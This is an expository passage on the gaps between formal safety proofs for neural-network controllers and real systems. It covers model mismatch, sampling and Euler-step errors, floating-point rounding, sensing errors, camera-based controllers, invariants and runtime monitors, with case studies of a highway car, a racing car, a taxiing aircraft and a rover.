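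Finding the error bound D is harder than using it. As in ReachNN, errors measured at sample points give a valid bound only when combined with a limit on how quickly the error can change between those points. ReachNN computes this limit from the network's weights, but here it depends on the unknown plant, so someone has to justify it on physical grounds. The bound must also hold throughout the tube, so the tool has to assume a region and then check that the tube stayed inside it. Statistical methods replace D with a bound that holds with a stated probability.

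A model can also be wrong about what the controller's commands do. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes an error of this kind in a published case study on highway driving. The specification lets the network brake, idle or accelerate. In the case study's simulator, the default commands instead raise or lower a target speed, and a low-level controller moves the car towards it. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, the brake command lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not apply to this simulator.

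A model monitor can check the model while the system is running. It compares each observed change of state with the changes the model allows, and raises an alarm if the observed change is not among them. Prebet and colleagues wanted to rely on their safety proof only when this check passed. The simulator's behavior deviated from the model so often that the full check would have disabled their protection in most of the state space, so they relaxed it to cover only the most safety-critical conditions.

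### The racing car

In a 2020 case study, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues, who developed Verisig, compared verification results with the behaviour of a small physical racing car. Neural networks steered the car using lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays. Verification could handle networks that took around 40 rays as input, while a typical lidar scan has 1,081.

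On the physical car, a successful proof was a good predictor of safe driving when the surroundings were similar to the modelled ones. The main problem was faulty lidar readings, which the model did not include and which could lead to crashes. The proofs were still valid, but only under their assumption that the measured distances were correct. Adding a disturbance to the modelled motion of the car would not have accounted for these faults, because the network was reacting to incorrect wall positions.

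### Control updates and delays

Whether a system is safe can depend on the timing assumption. In the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report, the single pendulum's controller meets its specification under sample-and-hold, but under continuous feedback the angle drops below its limit too late.

The controller does better with older information, possibly because the network slows the pendulum as it swings towards the upright position. With sample-and-hold, this braking starts slightly later, so the angle drops below the limit sooner.

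A system can also be safe under continuous feedback but unsafe under sampled control. Take the plant x′ = u with a network that computes u = −5x, an initial set [−1, 1] and an unsafe set x ≥ 2. Under continuous feedback, every trajectory decays towards zero, so the system stays safe. With a control period of half a second, the next sampled state is x − 2.5x = −1.5x. A trajectory that starts at 1 moves to −1.5 and then to 2.25, so it becomes unsafe within one second. A safety proof under either timing assumption therefore does not establish safety under the other.

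Real control computers have delays and irregular periods. A reachability tool can cover them by enclosing the plant's motion for every period length within known limits, but this widens the tube. Prebet and colleagues' model requires only that the controller run at least once every T seconds, so their safety proof holds for any schedule that meets this limit.

### Euler steps

A discrete-time proof often concerns a plant discretized by forward Euler integration, which treats the rate of change at the start of a step as constant for the whole step. The discretized plant can therefore be safe when the continuous one is unsafe, and vice versa.

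Prebet and colleagues saw the first kind of error in the highway simulator. Their car crashed in 181 cases with ordinary traffic and 40 in which the car in front braked hard, even though it performed an emergency stop that they proved sufficient. These crashes disappeared with shorter Euler steps.

When a car brakes steadily from speed v to a stop, Euler steps of length h overestimate its stopping distance by vh/2. If the rear car is 20 metres per second faster than the front car and both brake to a stop, the simulator underestimates the final gap between them by 10h metres, with h in seconds. This is 1 metre at ten steps per second and 10 centimetres at a hundred.

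For accelerating vehicles, the error has the opposite sign and can hide a real collision. A cart that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared travels 1 metre in the first second. Ten Euler steps give only 0.9 metres. A tool can therefore correctly prove that the Euler model does not reach a wall at 0.95 metres within that second, even though the real cart hits it.

By Taylor's theorem, one Euler step is off by at most h²/2 times the largest second derivative of the state during that step. For the cart's position, this is 0.01 metres. Adding a disturbance between 0 and 0.01 to each position update widens the final position to the interval [0.9, 1], which includes the wall, so the false proof fails. The competition's Euler models include no such disturbance, so proofs about them, such as CLIPPER's, do not apply to the continuous plants.

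### Rounding in the verifier

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so even a correct algorithm can return an incorrect bound. In double precision, adding 0.1 to zero ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. If a state starts at 0 and increases by 0.1 per step, and every state of 1 or more is unsafe, a program that calculates this way reports the tenth step as safe, although the true state is 1.

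Interval arithmetic prevents rounding errors from invalidating the bounds by rounding them outward. JuliaReach's plant solver uses interval arithmetic and Taylor models, and Sasaki and colleagues describe it as sound. OVERT also widens its bounds to allow for rounding, but then passes them to an optimization solver that has its own numerical tolerances. immrax has no such protection. Both the plant solver and the method that bounds the network need this protection, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic in either one can invalidate the proof.

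Rounding is usually a much smaller problem than the other assumptions. Double precision changes a number by about one part in 10¹⁶, while even the very thin safety margin in spacecraft docking is about 0.007. Rounding is a greater risk when a tube grows so large that the program has to subtract huge numbers from each other. This may be why NNV's sets failed to contain the true states in the comparison with OVERT.

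### The network that actually runs

Verification usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that researchers have reported discrepancies between the two. File formats introduce another gap, because most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format and so check the converted network rather than the original. ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute. For example, its documentation describes convolution, a standard operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

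A small example shows how a verified network can behave differently in practice. Suppose that the controller in the toy loop computes

u = M − ReLU(x + M), with M = 16,777,216.

For x between −1 and 1, the ReLU is always active, so u = −x in real arithmetic. Linear bound propagation collects the terms, gets this formula exactly and proves that the state halves at every step. But single-precision numbers just above M are 2 apart, so for any x from 0 to 1, the deployed program rounds x + M to M, returns u = 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Rounding the verifier's bounds outwards does not help, because the verifier cancels M before adding x, whereas the controller adds x to M first.

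Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, although someone could plant them deliberately. A tool can guard against the problem by bounding the controller's own rounding error and adding that bound to the error interval for the control value. Here the rounding error can be as large as 1, so the next state lies in 0.5x + [−0.5, 0.5] and the tube keeps its half-width of 1. This tube still proves that the state never reaches 2, but it no longer implies that the state approaches zero.

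Controllers that solve an optimization problem at every update have a similar gap between the ideal calculation and the real one, because they usually stop before they find the optimum. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless et al., 2026) therefore encloses the steps of the optimization algorithm along with the motion of the plant. Including more of the real controller in a proof can take a lot of computing time. The paper's controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane takes five steps of gradient descent per update. Computing the reachtube for five seconds of flight took 4,237 seconds, although each starting coordinate varied by only 0.00001 around its central value.

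### Errors in the measured state

Most of the proofs so far assume that the network receives the exact state. If it instead receives x + e, where e is a bounded error, the tool has to evaluate the network on a larger set. In the toy loop, the control value becomes −x − e and the next state 0.5x − 0.5e. With errors of up to 0.2, the tube's half-width approaches 0.2 instead of zero.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles sensing errors by working backwards from the unsafe states. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. For each starting state, the method computes the smallest value l can reach before the horizon under the worst disturbances and sensing errors. If this value is positive, the state is safe to start from. These values are the solution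 of a partial differential equation, which a program solves on a grid over the state space.

They apply the method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command:

u = tan(−0.013 · position − 0.44 · heading).

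Under the steering formula, a constant error in the heading estimate makes the aircraft settle where the two terms cancel, about 34 metres (0.44/0.013) from the centreline per radian of error. A constant error of 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, is therefore enough to push the aircraft to the edge of the permitted area. The formula also allows the worst errors to be calculated exactly, so this part of the analysis adds no conservatism.

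Lin and colleagues chose the error bounds by running the image network on test images from a flight simulator. They could verify the aircraft's starting state for bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the original controller failed, but others with different gains remained safe.

The result assumes that no error exceeds the bounds during the 20 seconds. If the error on each image had an independent 0.32% chance of exceeding them, this assumption would fail in about 6% of runs with one image per second and 47% with ten. A single large error will rarely push the aircraft off the runway, so these figures are not crash rates. However, successive images look alike, so an error caused by a shadow or a worn marking may last for many of them. The percentages are also based on simulated images, and errors on a real runway may be larger.

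Their second example is a rover that navigates in the dark, where its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Switching on the headlights resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues use the analysis to derive how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state. They also searched for unsafe starting states by running 10,000 simulations from every grid point, each with random errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states, probably because random errors partly cancel out, while the worst errors add up in the same direction.

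On a simpler version of the rover problem, NNV's sets of possibly unsafe states were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those of Lin and colleagues. Their tighter sets require a grid, which limits the method to plants with few state variables. With 100 points per axis, three variables need a million grid points and the quadrotor's 12 would need 10²⁴. The program also solves the equation numerically, so a strict proof would need a bound on the grid error.

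### Controllers that use a camera

A bound on the estimation error removes the need to specify which images the camera can produce. Without such a bound, a proof has to cover every image that could appear at a given state, and no formula describes them all.

One solution is to train a generative network G that draws an image from the state x and a few extra numbers z, which represent other variation in the scene. The combined function N(G(x, z)) is also a neural network, with a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A tool can bound its output for all x in the current state set and all z in a chosen box, then continue with the plant as usual. Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues used this method in 2021 for a taxiing aircraft. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) also used a generative network for the emergency-braking system on which Akinwande and colleagues later tested CLIPPER.

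Another option is a simplified renderer, a program that calculates each pixel from the geometry of the scene. Engineers can see what the renderer leaves out, which is difficult with a generative network because its training images determine what it can draw.

In both cases, the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. It does not cover rain, glare or a parked vehicle if the generator never produces images with them. Comparing generated images with real ones can reveal such gaps, but a finite number of comparisons cannot prove that every real image has a generated match. The proof is still useful because it covers combinations of position, heading and appearance that testing would miss.

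### Extending the proof beyond the horizon

A reachtube up to time T proves nothing about later times. For example, under x(k+1) = 1.05x(k), a state that starts at 1 stays below 2 for 14 steps and exceeds it at the fifteenth, so a proof that the state stays below 2 for ten steps would not reveal the later violation.

Sometimes a bounded tube is nevertheless enough to prove safety forever. Suppose that the following conditions hold:

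- the plant, the controller, the disturbance bounds and the unsafe set do not change over time;
- T is a whole number of control periods;
- the tube from X₀ avoids the unsafe set up to time T;
- the computed set at time T lies inside X₀.

Suppose the tube is safe up to time T and its set at time T lies inside X₀. Then every trajectory from X₀ is safe for all time. The proof is by induction over consecutive blocks of length T, which cover all future time. At time 0, the state is in X₀. If it is in X₀ at time mT, the controller takes a new sample at that moment, and the system behaves exactly as if it were starting again. The tube therefore contains the trajectory for the next T seconds, so the trajectory is safe during this time and back in X₀ at time (m+1)T.

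T must be a whole number of control periods because, between samples, the system's future depends on both the state and the control value still being applied.

In the toy loop, bounding the controller by a line plus an error term shrinks the tube from [−1, 1] to [−0.75, 0.75] in one step. The new interval lies inside the starting one, so this single step proves safety for all time. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is not contained in [−1, 1], so the same test fails.

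If the tool computes each set from the whole of the previous one, the same test also works for later sets, and the computation can stop as soon as some E(k) lies inside an earlier E(j). But a tool that keeps formulas in terms of the initial state may bound only the successors of states that are reachable from X₀. E(j) can contain other states, and the tube need not contain their successors.

Many benchmarks fail the test that the final set lies inside the initial one, because the system is supposed to move somewhere else. The quadrotor, for example, starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4 and ends near 1. A second analysis can start from a set around the target that contains the first one's final set. If the second tube is safe and returns to its starting set after a whole number of periods, the two proofs together establish safety for all time.

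### Proofs by invariant

An invariant is a set of states that the system can never leave. If it contains the initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for all time, and no reachtube is needed. Prebet and colleagues use this kind of proof for a car following another in a single lane. They wrote it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions.

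Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the car behind, and x₂ and v₂ those of the car in front. If b is the braking deceleration that the rear car can always achieve, c is the strongest deceleration of the front car, and L is the length of a car, the main condition of the invariant is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2c).

It means that, if both cars brake, the rear one stops before it hits the other. The controller may choose a different action only if braking will still prevent a collision at its next update, up to T seconds later. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with b = 5, c = 10, L = 5 and T = 1. The rear car can stop safely if the distance x₂ − x₁ is more than 50 metres. To maintain its speed for another second, it needs more than 80 metres, and to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared for that second, it needs more than 115.

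KeYmaera X verified these rules for arbitrary values of the constants, for trips of any length, and with reaction time and braking force varying within their bounds. To apply the result to a neural network, a verifier must check that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant. This check covers one evaluation of the network at a time, so errors cannot accumulate over many steps.

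Neither of the two networks that Prebet and colleagues trained passed the check. The verifier returned regions of states with a forbidden action, and they simulated one trajectory from each region:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars considered | 2 | up to 5 |
| Regions with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them (hours) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
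| Crashes when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network's training included few cases of a car braking hard. Prebet and colleagues added frequent emergency stops to the second network's training, and it then completed 1,000 random test runs behind a braking car without a crash. By the calculation for clean runs, this gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3% for starting states drawn the same way. The verifier still found thousands of starting states that lead to a crash.

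An invariant proof requires the network to act correctly at every speed and distance that the invariant allows, while a reachtube covers only what can happen from one initial set. A network may therefore be safe throughout its reachtube even if the invariant proof fails. Invariants are also harder to find. For two cars, the stopping distance suggests the right formula, but there is no equally obvious formula for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

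Even if the network fails the check, a monitor can protect the system while it runs by checking each action against the rules and replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones. When the front car braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a monitor and in none with one. VeriPhy, a companion tool to KeYmaera X, can generate such a monitor with provably correct machine arithmetic, but Prebet and colleagues tested a Python version without this guarantee.
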